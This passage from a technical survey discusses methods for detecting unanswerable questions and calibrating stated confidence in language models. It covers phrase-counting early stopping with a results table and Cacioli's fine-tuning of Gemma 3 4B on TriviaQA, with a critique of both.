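Suppose μ and σ are both 500. After 2,000 tokens, the expected number of phrases is four, with a standard deviation of two. If the program makes eight checks and accepts a 5% chance of a false stop over all of them, the cut-off is a z of about 2.5. The program would therefore stop a chain with ten phrases (z = 3) but let one with eight (z = 2) continue.

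The table shows results averaged over 12 reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems. For comparison, it includes a version that used DEER's confidence score instead of the phrases.

| Questions | Answerable, stopped by phrases | Unanswerable, stopped by phrases | Tokens saved on unanswerable | Answerable, stopped by DEER score | Unanswerable, stopped by DEER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
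| GSM-MC | 4% | 70% | 61% | 5% | 37% |
| UMWP | 3% | 47% | 38% | 2% | 19% |
| MiP | 1% | 71% | 63% | 17% | 62% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 1% | 66% | 59% | 20% | 53% |

Without intervention, the models declined to answer between 0.5% and 9% of the unanswerable questions, so the phrases caught most of the ones the models would otherwise have answered. DEER's score was good at detecting finished chains but poor at detecting unanswerable questions, and it stopped many good chains on the less familiar datasets. The phrases worked least well on UMWP because many of its chains ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

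Counting the doubts expressed in a chain takes little compute and helps protect against invented premises, which agreement among chains is poor at detecting. But it can only catch doubts that appear in the text. If a chain assumes 60 miles an hour without comment, or recalls a wrong date without hesitation, Xie and colleagues' program has nothing to count.

### Teaching one response what ten would show

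Rewards based on agreement, such as FiSCoRe's, move the sampling into training. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to try a simpler version on Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model that does not reason at length. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in almost 98% of its TriviaQA answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

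Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and counted how many were right. The count set the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. The study calls this distilling self-consistency, but the target depends on how many answers were correct, not on how many agreed. A question with ten identical wrong answers gets a target of 5%, whereas a target based on agreement would have been the highest possible.

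Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose majority answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy falling from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered decision rule, this result meant stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low confidence targets, so the model was trained almost entirely on high ones and learned to state high confidence on every question.

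After seeing the failure, Cacioli changed the training set to all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions. The model's uncertainty over the first token of its answer, which also takes only one response to measure, scored 0.701. A control model trained on the same confidences in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format.

The study compares 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, and describes the difference as the loss from compressing ten responses into one. But the 0.999 comes from using the reference answers to count how many samples were right, and that count will naturally predict whether another attempt is right. Agreement without a reference would have scored lower, because the model got some questions wrong in every sample. All ten samples were wrong on 36% of the training questions.

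The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, each for about half the questions. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% confidence and 77% of the time at 95%. A system that declined at 5% would answer about half the questions and get 23% of those wrong, whereas the original model got 43% wrong when it answered everything. Users could not choose a threshold in between. Accuracy over all questions was also 7.5 points lower than before training. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

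Before any of this training, a simple classifier applied to the original model's internal state reached an AUROC of up to 0.837 on the TriviaQA questions. A developer with access to the model's internals and some labeled answers would get a better signal from such a classifier than from Cacioli's trained confidence, from a single response and with no loss of accuracy.
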